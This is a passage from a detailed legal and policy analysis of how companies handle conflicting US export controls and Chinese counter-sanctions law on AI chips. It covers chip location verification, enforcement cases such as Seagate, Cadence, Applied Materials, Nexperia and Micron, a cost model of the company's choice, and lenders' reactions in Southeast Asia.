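American lawmakers want a mechanism that works even if the owner would prefer to hide the chip. The chip has to answer an outside signal and prove its identity with a key the owner cannot change. This makes the mechanism useful against smugglers, but it also makes China suspicious, because regulators there see a foreign-controlled component inside their data centres that reports to a company under US jurisdiction.

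China's Cybersecurity Law forbids suppliers to put malicious programs in network products, and requires them to tell users and obtain consent if a product collects users' information. An undisclosed tracking function in a chip could breach these duties. A disclosed one might comply, but officials might still tell state companies not to buy the chip. If a Chinese data centre sent location records knowing they would go to BIS, Article 36 could also apply.

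The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, argues that timed signals protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance. This is a fair response to fears about customers' data, since a signed random number and a delay reveal nothing about what the chip is computing. It does not address the fear of remote control, because a buyer can measure what a chip sends but cannot easily prove that the chip has no hidden command to switch it off. Publishing the code would help, and Fleet Intelligence is open source, but buyers still could not inspect everything inside the chip.

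If the United States required the feature and China banned chips that had it, Nvidia could obey both laws by not selling them in China. Nvidia would lose sales, and Chinese data centres would lose access to the chips. The conflict would be more direct for equipment already in use, for example if Nvidia's terms required a Chinese group's Malaysian data centre to run the software and Chinese regulators ordered the group to remove it.

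The Commerce Department could avoid much of this when it writes the requirements. Checking which country a chip is in adds little when BIS has licensed the chip for China, because it is supposed to be there. The department could accept inspections or company attestations for those sales and keep timed signals for countries such as Malaysia, where smuggling is the concern. But inspections in China would need Beijing's cooperation, and an attestation from a Chinese buyer would again raise the question of whether Article 36 lets the buyer tell BIS where its chips are.

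## Penalties imposed on companies by each side

A company that has to break one of two laws will look at how each government has punished others that broke its rules. The United States has imposed far larger fines than China has. China's published fines on foreign companies are small, but it has barred some of them from parts of its market, and its courts have begun helping Chinese claimants recover money from companies that followed US restrictions.

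### American fines and blacklisting

In August 2020 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its foreign direct product rules to some goods bound for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. Of the three companies that made the hard drives Huawei needed, two promptly stopped selling to it, but Seagate continued and became its only supplier. By September 2021 Seagate had shipped Huawei about 7.4 million drives worth $1.1 billion, according to *BIS Imposes $300 Million Penalty Against Seagate Technology LLC* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). BIS fined Seagate $300 million, which it called its largest standalone administrative penalty. It also required audits and issued a denial order that would cut Seagate off from goods under the Export Administration Regulations, but suspended the order for five years. Seagate admitted the conduct but told WorldECR (2023) that it had believed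 at the time it was complying.

Cadence Design Systems, a Californian maker of chip design tools, agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty to conspiring to break export controls. Its customer was a Chinese military university on the Entity List that bought under another name. The US Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* describes an email in which Cadence's head of sales in China told colleagues to write the university's real name only in Chinese characters. Cadence agreed to nearly $118 million in criminal penalties and over $95 million in civil penalties. The agencies that imposed them credited part of each payment against the other, which brought the total to just over $140.6 million.

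Cadence did not receive full credit for cooperating, partly because it had not arranged interviews with some of its employees in China on its own initiative. The department did not blame Chinese law for this. But a 2018 Chinese law forbids people in China to assist foreign criminal proceedings without official approval, so a company that obeys it may pay a larger American fine. Cadence dropped the university's alias as a customer in September 2020 and a related chip company in March 2021, shortly before China adopted the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. A company that did the same today could be sued in China.

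In February 2026 Applied Materials, a US maker of chip manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million for shipments to SMIC, China's leading chip foundry. The company had moved the final assembly of some machines to South Korea and sent them on to SMIC without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) lists 56 violations, two of them attempts. According to the order, the company sped up the Korean route because it feared losing business to foreign competitors if the bureau delayed or refused licences. SMIC had bought about $1.4 billion of Applied Materials' tools between 2016 and 2020. The fine was twice the value of the goods, the maximum the statute allows. TrendForce, citing Reuters, reported that Applied Materials said the Justice Department and the securities regulator had closed their inquiries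 without taking action.

BIS attributed the Seagate and Applied Materials sales to commercial reasons, and Cadence's Chinese sales staff earned commission. The official accounts include no mention of a Chinese order compelling the sales. These cases therefore show the penalties for breaking US export law for profit. The closest American example of a penalty for obeying Chinese law is the daily fine a US judge imposed on three Chinese banks in 2019 for withholding records.

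Cases about diverted AI chips have so far led to accusations and restrictions more often than fines. In the Super Micro case of March 2026, prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker, not the company. On 23 November 2026, BIS moved to add seven firms in Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia to the Entity List, including Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the firms were or would become involved in diversion. It did not have to prove diversion in court. ChinaTechNews' *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that Megaspeed has previously denied wrongdoing. Megaspeed now needs a licence for US exports, which officials are expected to refuse, according to Reuters' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

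Within a day, Malaysia advised its data centres not to host the seven firms, lease them space or provide services to them, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). The trade ministry had already opened its own inquiry and told the Associated Press and other media that Malaysia would not let anyone use the country to get around export controls. If a customer complains, a Johor landlord that follows this advice can cite its own government's wishes, which is a better answer than citing pressure from Washington.

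### Damages in Chinese courts

The first suit under Article 12 of the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law ended in a settlement. A Chinese marine engineering company had built equipment for a foreign customer's ship under a contract worth about $19.45 million. On 12 June 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned the Chinese company over alleged services to Russia, and the customer withheld the last payment of $11.86 million. In September the Nanjing Maritime Court seized the ship, and in October the Chinese company sued for 86 million yuan, according to Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* (2026).

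According to Morrison Foerster (2025), the customer obtained a US licence to pay money to the court instead of to the sanctioned company, then deposited 99.7 million yuan (about $13.8 million) as security. The court paid the claimant from this deposit and released the ship. The parties settled 39 days after the suit began, according to Wolters Kluwer's *China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law*. The contract had provided for arbitration abroad, but the customer gave up that right. The settlement shows how much pressure a court can apply when it holds a valuable asset, but it left open whether the customer would have lost at trial.

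In a later case, the Shanghai Maritime Court did rule against a company that cited US restrictions. In October 2022 the shipping line Ocean Network Express, through its Singapore company, agreed to carry surveillance equipment to Panama for the Hong Kong subsidiary of Hikvision, a Chinese manufacturer on the US Entity List. When the cargo arrived, the carrier asked who the final users were. The customer said some goods were going to Venezuela and Nicaragua but refused to give further details, so the carrier shipped everything back to Shanghai. The court ordered the carrier to pay the full value of the cargo, 4.99 million yuan (about $700,000), plus interest. Squire Patton Boggs reports that nobody appealed.

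The court held that the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law applied even if the parties had validly chosen Singapore law, and that obeying US export controls was no defence. The listed manufacturer was neither the claimant nor a party to the contract (Morrison Foerster, 2026). China's Supreme People's Court published the ruling in June 2026 as a reference for other courts.

This case is the closest precedent for rented chips. A Malaysian operator that asks a customer for ownership records, receives too little and cancels the contract would be in much the same position as the carrier. The court ordered compensation for the refusal to deliver, not for the carrier's questions. The carrier was following its own compliance policy, and the customer maintained that US controls did not cover the cargo, whereas an operator may legally have no choice under the remote access rule. That difference would probably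 not protect the operator in China, because the court rejected obedience to US export controls as an excuse.

Larger claims are pending. In early 2026 Haiyue, a Chinese energy company, sued the Chinese subsidiaries of two US banks in Beijing and Shanghai. Haiyue, which is not itself under sanctions, wants about $40 million plus interest for transfers that never reached a Hong Kong oil trader. The banks told Haiyue that they had frozen the money or released it to the US Treasury, according to Morrison Foerster.

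In September 2025, the Dutch government intervened in Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. A Dutch court then suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive and put most of Wingtech's votes under an administrator. Wingtech sued in Guangdong for 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion). The defendants are three Nexperia companies and three Dutch executives, according to Orrick's *China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Action* (2026).

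Nexperia has brought its own claim in the Netherlands, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026). In November the Dutch court ordered Wingtech to withdraw certain claims in China, with penalties of up to €300 million if it does not. Wingtech said it would appeal and that the ruling had no effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). If a Chinese court took the opposite view of the lawsuit, Wingtech would itself face conflicting rulings.

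### Chinese blacklists, fines and informal pressure

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) created the unreliable entity list in 2020 for foreign companies that cut off or discriminate against Chinese firms without commercial justification, or that harm China's interests. A listing can restrict a company's trade, investment and staff travel. In September 2024 the ministry began investigating PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein and Tommy Hilfiger, for allegedly refusing to buy cotton from Xinjiang, where the United States accuses China of using forced labour. WilmerHale's *MOFCOM Initiates Investigation into PVH Group Under China's Unreliable Entity List Regime* (2024) lists the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law among the investigation's legal grounds. MOFCOM listed PVH on 4 February 2025, the day new US tariffs on Chinese goods took effect.

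McLarty Associates' *China's Unreliable Entity List* (2025) argues that PVH could not correct its conduct without breaking US law. That is true of clothes it imports into the United States, where the law presumes that Xinjiang goods involve forced labour. The import ban does not cover clothes made and sold in China, so PVH could in theory have kept a separate supply chain there, though this would have badly damaged its reputation. PVH told Export Compliance Daily that it was seeking a "positive resolution" (*US Fashion Company Hoping to Resolve Placement on Chinese Unreliable Entity List*, 2025). A few weeks later, MOFCOM explained that companies could leave the list by correcting their conduct, according to Geopolitechs' *China's MOFCOM*.

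In October 2025, MOFCOM blacklisted TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to see who made them, and barred organisations in China from dealing with it or giving it data. TechInsights had reported finding foreign components in Huawei's AI processors. MOFCOM accused the companies it listed that day, as a group, of offences that included helping foreign governments suppress Chinese firms. No foreign law had required TechInsights to publish its research.

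China's restrictions on the memory chip maker Micron cost it more than any Chinese fine has cost a company. In May 2023 China's internet regulator announced that Micron's products had failed a security review and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. Micron estimated that this put a low-double-digit percentage of its worldwide revenue at risk. The regulator published no technical evidence, and the review began less than six months after the first broad US chip controls on China. Most outside observers saw it as retaliation, which China denies.

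Police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American corporate investigations firm, in March 2023 and detained five Chinese employees, whom they released two years later. The city's statistics bureau took about 10.7 million yuan ($1.5 million) from the firm in fines and confiscated income for conducting surveys for foreign clients without approval. Officials did not accuse Mintz of obeying foreign sanctions, but firms like it do the research behind many know-your-customer and forced-labour checks, so the case made it riskier to hire anyone to trace company ownership inside China.

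Nvidia faces a more direct contradiction between US and Chinese rules. In 2020 China's market regulator approved its purchase of the network company Mellanox on condition that it keep supplying processors to China on fair and non-discriminatory terms. US export controls later prohibited it from selling its best processors there. The regulator opened an antitrust investigation in December 2024 and announced a preliminary finding of a violation in September 2025 but gave no details. Chinese law allows fines of up to 10% of a company's annual sales. The White House said in November 2025 that China had agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies, and there is no public record of a fine. The separate summons over the H20 chip also ended without an announced penalty.

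HSBC came under pressure in China for giving information to US prosecutors. In 2012 the bank had paid about $1.9 billion over money laundering and sanctions failures, under an agreement that obliged it to cooperate with them. It later gave them material on its dealings with Huawei, which they used in the case against the company's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou. In 2020 the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, accused HSBC of helping to frame Huawei, and another state newspaper suggested that the bank might go on China's unreliable entity list. HSBC denied framing Huawei, and China never publicly listed or fined it, but the bank could not ignore the threat because it earns much of its profit in Hong Kong and mainland China.

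No penalty has yet been published under the May 2026 order protecting five refiners. In August the Justice Ministry used Decree 835 again, issuing a ban against an EU investigation of a Chinese e-commerce company's purchase of a German retailer. CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026) describes that ban and a separate listing of seven American organisations, but mentions no punishment for breaching a ban.

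### Which cases punished obedience

The table separates companies that China penalised for obeying a foreign government from those it penalised for other reasons. US cases appear first. "Retaliation" means a response to a government's actions, regardless of the company's own conduct.

| Company | Conduct | Legal basis | Penalty and result | What it punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate, 2023 | Sold drives to Huawei without licences | EAR | $300m; audits; suspended denial order | Breach of US law |
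| Cadence, 2025 | Supplied a listed military university | US criminal law and EAR | Over $140.6m; agreed to plead guilty | Breach of US law |
| Applied Materials, 2026 | Shipped tools to SMIC without licences | EAR | About $252m; audits | Breach of US law |
| Men affiliated with Super Micro, 2026 | Alleged chip smuggling | US criminal law | Charges | Alleged breach of US law |
| Megaspeed, 2026 | Suspected chip diversion | Entity List | Licence requirement; denies wrongdoing | Suspected breach of US law |
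| Unnamed ship equipment customer, 2024 | Withheld $11.86m from a sanctioned firm | Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law | Ship seized; paid after US licence | Obedience to US law |
| Ocean Network Express, ruling published 2026 | Returned Hikvision cargo | Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law | 4.99m yuan plus interest | Obedience, perhaps beyond what US law required |
| Two US banks' Chinese units, 2026 | Did not complete transfers | Principles of Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law and Blocking Rules | About $40m claimed; pending | Alleged obedience to US law |
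| Nexperia and executives, 2026 | Allegedly carried out Dutch measures | Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law | 8bn yuan claimed; pending | Disputed |
| PVH, 2025 | Avoided Xinjiang cotton | Unreliable entity list | Listed; no announced fine | Disputed: obedience or retaliation |
| TechInsights, 2025 | Published research on Huawei chips | Unreliable entity list | Ban on dealings in China | Disputed; no duty to obey |
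| Micron, 2023 | Alleged security risks | Cybersecurity review | Partial loss of market | Probably retaliation |
| Mintz Group, 2023 | Unapproved surveys | Rules on foreign-related surveys | About 10.7m yuan; staff detained | Disputed |
| Nvidia, 2024–25 | Alleged breach of merger conditions | Anti-Monopoly Law | Preliminary finding; no known fine | Disputed: obedience or retaliation |
| HSBC, 2018–20 | Gave US prosecutors Huawei material | None used | Public threats | Obedience, by informal pressure |
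| Anyone breaching the May 2026 order | Obeying sanctions on five refiners | Blocking Rules | None announced | Would punish obedience |

Only two completed formal cases clearly penalised a company for following US restrictions, and both protected private claimants. The amounts roughly matched the claimants' losses and included no large punitive sum. The measures that made a company lose a market, such as those against Micron, are the hardest to connect with anything the company did. Some Chinese measures have no connection with company conduct, so a company can't avoid them by serving its Chinese customers faithfully. Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026) traces the June restrictions on US firms to the Pentagon's decision to add Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent to its list of Chinese military companies.

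### A model of the company's choice

Consider a company that must either refuse a Chinese customer, as US law requires, or keep it, as Chinese law demands. If it refuses, it loses the customer's profit and may face punishment in China. If it keeps the customer, it may face punishment in the United States. A company that cares only about average losses would compare:

cost of refusing = profit from the customer + chance of Chinese punishment × its cost

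cost of keeping = chance of US punishment × its cost

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a cloud company with a large business in China rents chips in Malaysia to a customer in Shenzhen and expects $20 million in profit from the rest of the contract. It estimates a 30% chance of US punishment, which would cost $500 million, made up of a $50 million fine and $450 million in lost profit because it could no longer buy new chips. It estimates a 5% chance that China would punish it for refusing to continue the contract, which would cost $400 million, nearly all of it in lost business.

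refusing: $20m + 5% × $400m = $40m

keeping: 30% × $500m = $150m

The company refuses the customer. Chinese enforcement changes the choice only when the cost of refusing passes $150 million:

($150m − $20m) ÷ $400m = 32.5%

The chance of Chinese punishment would therefore have to rise from 5% to above 32.5%. The threshold moves a lot with the company's circumstances.

| Hypothetical company | Expected US cost of keeping the customer | Cost if China punishes a refusal | Chance of Chinese punishment that flips the choice |
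|---|---|---|---|
| The cloud company above | $150m | $400m | 32.5% |
| Same company, weaker US enforcement (10% chance) | $50m | $400m | 7.5% |
| Same company, larger Chinese business | $150m | $1bn | 13% |
| Operator with no business in China | $150m | $10m | None; it refuses even if punishment is certain |
| Global bank, 10% chance of a $10bn loss without dollar banking | $1bn | $8bn | About 12% |

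The bank's customer is also worth $20 million in this example. The bank's threshold is low because, roughly like HSBC, it has so much to lose in China. A bank with only $500 million at stake there would refuse the customer even if Chinese punishment were certain.

The real cases suggest that American fines alone are a weaker deterrent than they appear. Applied Materials paid the statutory maximum of twice the value of the goods. If a seller earned a 30% margin on such sales and considered only the money, it would expect to profit whenever the chance of a fine was below 15%, half its margin. Seagate's fine was slightly more than twice what BIS estimated as its net profit, so the same calculation breaks even at a chance of just under 50%. The suspended denial order threatened Seagate with a much larger loss.

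China could quickly make punishment more likely by issuing an order against the remote access rule and penalising one well-known company. Washington could then do the same on its side, as it did when Secretary of State Rubio warned companies against obeying the May order. A company that had switched to following China's order might then have to switch back.

The model also leaves out the personal risk to executives, who may weigh their own freedom more heavily than the company's average loss. Both countries can act against them. US prosecutors charge individuals, and Wingtech's suit names three. Since September 2026 a Chinese regulation has expressly allowed officials to refuse entry to foreigners on the country's sanctions lists, according to CMS. The timing of penalties also matters. Applied Materials paid its fine nearly four years after its last shipment, while the customer in Nanjing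 lost the use of its ship within three months of withholding payment.

### Limits of the public record

Nobody can calculate the model's probabilities from these cases, because the number of companies that broke each law without consequences is unknown. Seagate's two competitors stopped supplying Huawei, and there is no public record that China punished either. Many more companies have probably dropped Chinese customers quietly and given a commercial reason.

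The US record is fuller because BIS and the Justice Department publish settlements with detailed accounts of the conduct. These accounts are the agencies' versions, which companies agree to in order to end a case. Officials also act in ways that outsiders rarely see. BIS first used a private letter to tell Applied Materials to stop unlicensed sales to SMIC, and the 2026 order describes what happened inside the company after the letter arrived.

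Chinese records are less complete and more selective. The Nanjing settlement is not public, and the official summary of the case does not name the parties. The Supreme People's Court published the Shanghai ruling because it wanted other courts to follow it, so claims that failed may be missing from the record. Haiyue and Wingtech disclosed their suits in stock exchange filings, which a private company would not have had to make. Informal pressure, such as a phone call, a slow customs inspection or a hint to state-owned buyers, produces no court judgment, and a company that depends on the Chinese market has good reason not to mention it.

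## How companies resolve the conflict in practice

Companies facing conflicting American and Chinese rules usually look for a way to avoid choosing between them before a court or regulator forces a choice. Some ask a government for permission. Others drop the customer without saying why, divide the business by country, leave a market, or ask their own government to negotiate. Since November 2026, lenders and host governments have sometimes decided before the company could.

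### Asking for permission

A licence lets a company keep its customer without breaking either law, which no other route does reliably. The Austrian bank BAWAG got a US licence that resolved its Cuban dispute, and Clearstream got the European Commission's permission to obey US sanctions on Iran. China grants exemptions too. On 4 October 2025 MOFCOM barred the Chinese plants of the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia from exporting certain components. Nexperia said in its *Update on company developments* (2025) that it was seeking an exemption, and a month later it reported that exports were resuming, though only through exemptions. These waived a Chinese export ban, and MOFCOM may be less willing to exempt a company that wants to follow an American rule.

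For data centre operators, the main drawbacks are delay and uncertainty. The Indonesian cloud company Zankore signed a loan of up to $3.1 billion in September 2026 to buy Nvidia-powered equipment. According to AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026), a Reuters story, Zankore's lenders now want to know whether it can lawfully receive and use the chips in Indonesia. They are also considering what would happen if US officials delayed, refused or later withdrew a licence. Zankore has not drawn any of the money.

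Applying for a licence also exposes the operator, which has to tell BIS about its Chinese customers and, if BIS refuses, can no longer say that it didn't know it needed a licence. The application also depends on the customer's cooperation. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the November rule presumes an exporter knows of a prohibited use when a foreign data centre will not or cannot disclose ownership information. An operator whose tenant withholds its shareholder records may therefore lose its chip supplier too.

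### Dropping the customer quietly

A Chinese customer that sues under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law has to link a supplier's refusal to do business to a foreign measure. Companies that fear American penalties more than Chinese ones therefore have a reason to obey the American rule and cite price, credit or capacity as the reason for refusing, or give no explanation.

Bridge Data Centres, a data centre operator owned by the US investment firm Bain Capital, used to sell capacity in Malaysia to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips. In February 2026 Bridge told its lenders that another provider, Zenlayer, had replaced Megaspeed. The letter gave no reason, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026). BIS blacklisted Megaspeed nine months later. As a Singaporean company, Megaspeed would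 have had difficulty using China's laws, but even a Chinese customer dropped in the same way would have had little evidence to show a court.

Staying silent about the reason for ending a service works less well when the timing reveals it. A tenant that loses its chips a week before the February 2027 deadline for existing services can probably infer the reason without written evidence. A false explanation is worse than none, because it may contradict what the company has told BIS.

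Loan agreements may now provide evidence of a company's motive for dropping a Chinese tenant. Citigroup and JPMorgan added terms to a proposed loan to Bridge that make the borrower responsible for following US export controls. The loan could grow to $6.6 billion. Dina (2026), in *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan*, relays a Bloomberg report that a breach could let the banks declare a default. If a borrower signed such terms and later dropped a Chinese tenant for "commercial reasons", the tenant's lawyers could point to its written promise to obey American rules.

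### Refusing more than the law requires

Lawyers call it overcompliance when a company turns away business that the law allows. Checking a customer takes time and money, and the company may still get it wrong. Losing the customer may cost less than a fine or a blacklisting, so a cautious company refuses that customer and any others who look similar.

A 2024 study by Matteo Crosignani of the New York Federal Reserve and other economists examined US suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls. The suppliers became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including those the controls did not target. The study estimated that affected suppliers together lost $130 billion in market value, and it found no evidence that they had replaced the lost customers with others in the US or friendly countries. Some suppliers may have cut ties because they correctly expected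 the next round of controls to reach more of their customers, rather than out of excess caution.

The US-China Business Council, which lobbies for American companies in China, surveyed 130 of its members in 2025, and about 40% reported harm from US export controls. Many had lost sales or customers, or had gained a reputation as unreliable suppliers. The figure does not show how many of these losses were avoidable, because it combines sales that the law prohibited with sales that companies gave up out of caution.

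The best-known case in AI chips involves the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights found a TSMC-made component in a Huawei AI processor, and TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, the Chinese designer whose order matched the component. In November TSMC told Chinese designers, including those with no known link to Huawei, that it would no longer make their AI chips on its most advanced processes, 7 nanometres and below.

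It is hard to say how much of this was overcompliance. Reuters reported that the US Commerce Department had ordered the halt in a letter to TSMC, but the letter was private, so outsiders cannot compare what it required with what the company did. TSMC also had no quick way to tell an honest designer from a front for Huawei. In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more over the Huawei component, which makes its caution understandable. Designers that lost access had a new reason to use Chinese foundries, where American checks do not reach. TSMC has a factory in Nanjing, but there is no public record of China punishing it for the halt.

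Banks also refused business before any rule required it. The Star's *Bankers fear US scrutiny of loans involving chips* (January 2026) describes a Western bank that turned down a data centre deal because it considered the risk of a US reaction too high. Yet in 2025 JPMorgan and Citigroup, weighing similar risks, had each committed about $120 million to a Bridge facility in Malaysia whose clients included the Chinese technology company ByteDance.

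Overcompliance is expensive in Southeast Asia because Chinese companies dominate the market for rented AI chips there (Garcia Herrero 2026, *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*). It also weakens a company's position in court, since a company that refuses only what the law forbids can at least argue that it had no choice.

### Dividing the business: Nexperia

A company can try to divide itself so that each part answers to only one government. It gives each country its own subsidiary, staff, servers and equipment, and stops sharing customer records between them. The law firm Dentons did this in August 2023, when it separated from its Chinese partner firm, Dacheng, and told clients that new Chinese data and cybersecurity rules had made this necessary. A law firm can divide fairly easily because its offices do not need each other's products.

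The split is much harder for a manufacturer such as Nexperia, which makes transistors and other simple chips for cars and electronics. It produces wafers, the silicon discs that hold the chips, in Germany and Britain. Before the dispute, about 70% of its shipments came from a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, that assembled and tested finished chips, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*.

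The United States put Nexperia's owner, Wingtech, on the Entity List in December 2024. In June 2025 US officials told the Dutch government that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who also controlled Wingtech (Dutch News, *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June*, 2025). On 29 September BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended Wingtech's restrictions to Nexperia. The next day the Dutch government invoked a 1952 emergency law for the first time and forbade Nexperia to move assets or dismiss executives without permission. A week later an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang.

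The Dutch economy minister denied acting under foreign pressure, and the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) states that the court acted independently. The court had its own reasons, including Zhang's order that Nexperia buy from another of his companies about three times as many wafers as it needed. But the sequence of events suggests that the threat of losing the American market influenced the outcome, whatever legal grounds the Dutch authorities used.

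MOFCOM's export ban then separated the Dongguan plant from the rest of the company. Nexperia's Chinese managers told employees they could ignore instructions from overseas, according to The Standard's *Nexperia tells Chinese staff to ignore orders from Dutch HQ*. On 29 October 2025 Nexperia announced it had stopped sending wafers directly to the Chinese plant because the plant refused to pay for them. Headquarters also accused the Chinese managers of taking company seals and telling customers to pay into unauthorised bank accounts. Just Auto's *Dutch court orders Nexperia probe* reports that the Dutch court later found the split had severely disrupted production and put customer deliveries at risk.

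By September 2026 Nexperia operated as two systems. The Chinese side could not get wafers from Europe, so it developed replacements with Chinese manufacturers and expected to source its three main product lines entirely within China by the end of the year. Headquarters could not use the plants in Dongguan and Wuxi, and was adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and with outside manufacturers. Nexperia is suing Wingtech and three other defendants for $2 billion, accusing them of setting up a competing supply chain (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*).

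Each side has obtained orders from its own courts. In August 2026 the Dongguan court froze Nexperia's stakes in five Chinese subsidiaries, worth about 2.14 billion yuan (Evertiq's *Chinese court freezes Nexperia assets worth €270 million* (2026)). In November the Dutch court ordered Wingtech to withdraw claims in Dongguan and allowed Nexperia's court-appointed officials to look for investors. Wingtech has also suffered, with revenue falling 93% in the first nine months of 2026 (Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*).

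The two sides dispute whether the split should become permanent. Wingtech told the Shanghai stock exchange that the officials had proposed a "Two Circles" structure, in which Wingtech would keep the Chinese companies and hold only a minority stake in the rest. The officials deny they are preparing to divide Nexperia, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). They also warn that export controls would endanger the company if Wingtech regained control. If the Affiliates Rule returns in January 2027, reducing Wingtech to a minority stake would take Nexperia outside the rule, unless other listed shareholders brought the total to 50%.

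A data centre group would find it easier to separate its operations than Nexperia did, because a site in Johor can run without one in Shanghai. Both sites would still need chips, however, and US rules would apply to American technology in either half of the group. The parent company would also have to give up control of one half, which owners rarely do willingly.

### Leaving a market

Total left Iran and Meliá left Cuba when staying threatened their access to the United States. The US memory chip maker Micron has partly withdrawn from China. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Micron would stop supplying server chips to data centres there because its business had not recovered from China's 2023 restrictions, but that it planned to keep selling to Chinese car and phone makers.

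A company that leaves China avoids future conflicts but can still face claims over past conduct. Chinese officials could also treat a sudden departure as an interruption of normal transactions under Decree 834, the supply chain regulation. The safest way to leave is to let contracts expire, pay staff and suppliers, and leave behind anything a Chinese customer could claim. This can take years, while a US rule may give the company only 90 days.

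Companies can also withdraw from the American side. DayOne, ByteDance's largest data centre supplier, has paused its plan to list shares in the United States, according to the Chinese financial news report *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资 数百亿贷款骤停* (中财网, 2026). An operator that avoids American investors must still follow the chip rules, but fewer American institutions can ask about its customers.

### Asking the home government for help

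Governments can offer each other concessions that companies cannot. Nexperia's exports resumed without a court having to decide which government was right, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in late October 2025 and agreed to a trade truce. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year, China loosened its export ban, and the Dutch government suspended its emergency order in November. The deal was temporary and did not settle who controls Nexperia or who owes whom money.

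Companies in smaller countries can expect less help from their governments. Singapore's government responded to the remote access rule within hours, saying it was studying the measure, consulting affected companies and exploring "trusted access" with US authorities. It did not contest Washington's right to make the rule. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) quotes the government's statement that Singapore does "not condone" companies using the country to get around other countries' laws, including export controls. A Singaporean operator can therefore hope for easier licences, but not for a blocking law.

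### Host countries and lenders after November 2026

Malaysia went further than Singapore. On 18 November its government said data centres must comply with the US rules, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Six days later the government advised them to cut off the seven firms on the US blacklist.

Malaysia has a lot to lose by taking China's side. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, reports that data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, worth 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion). The United States was the largest foreign investor with about 60 billion ringgit, against around 38 billion each from China and Singapore. The US government had also warned that it might restrict trade with countries that tolerate evasion. But a ministry's statement is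 not a statute, so a tenant could still sue in Malaysia for breach of contract.

Lenders reacted even faster than governments. On 25 November Bloomberg reported that banks and funds had slowed or paused financing for projects that served ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. El Financiero's *¿Se ‘enfría’ el negocio de la IA?* (2026) carries the Bloomberg story in Spanish, and Faisal's account adds that four loans worth $7.8 billion faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders:

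| Borrower | Loan | Chinese customers reported | Lenders' reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres, Malaysia | $6.6bn | ByteDance | Some lenders held off for further checks |
| Aolani, Singapore | $480m | ByteDance | Five lenders discussed pulling out |
| Digital Halo, Malaysia | $372m | Alibaba | One bank decided to pass |
| Thai data centre (probably the fourth loan) | $300m | Not reported | A private credit fund withdrew |

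中财网 reported the Thai loan, which brings the total to $7.75 billion, matching Bloomberg's figure. None of the four deals had been reported as cancelled.

The banks are cautious partly because the Export Administration Regulations forbid anyone to finance a controlled item while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. A bank that lends money for chips after learning that the borrower plans to serve a large Chinese tenant without a licence could break that rule. The banks' reactions also depended on how easily the United States could enforce its rules against them. When Citigroup and JPMorgan changed their terms, about a dozen bankers at Asian and European lenders told Bloomberg that their own banks' terms had not changed and that American banks faced the greater risk.

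Lenders have since become stricter. Manoj Purush, who manages the Singapore office of the law firm Reed Smith, told Reuters that lenders may require borrowers to show a US licence before releasing money for chips. He also expects data centre operators to ask who will use the computing power and to require customers to report changes in ownership or use. Lenders now ask about licences even outside the five countries where suppliers need one to sell advanced chips to non-American buyers. They have asked whether the cloud company PaleBlueDot needs a licence for a South Korean site intended for the Chinese social media platform Xiaohongshu. If Xiaohongshu used the chips only to choose which posts to show, the exemption for recommender systems might apply, but the lenders would have to trust its account of how it used them.

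These private checks may last longer than official ones because they serve an ordinary commercial purpose, which makes them hard to block. A Chinese tenant could object to an operator collecting ownership records for the US Commerce Department, but it could less easily object to a bank checking who will pay the rent that repays its loan. The bank's check collects the same information, which stays with the operator and the lender unless BIS demands it.

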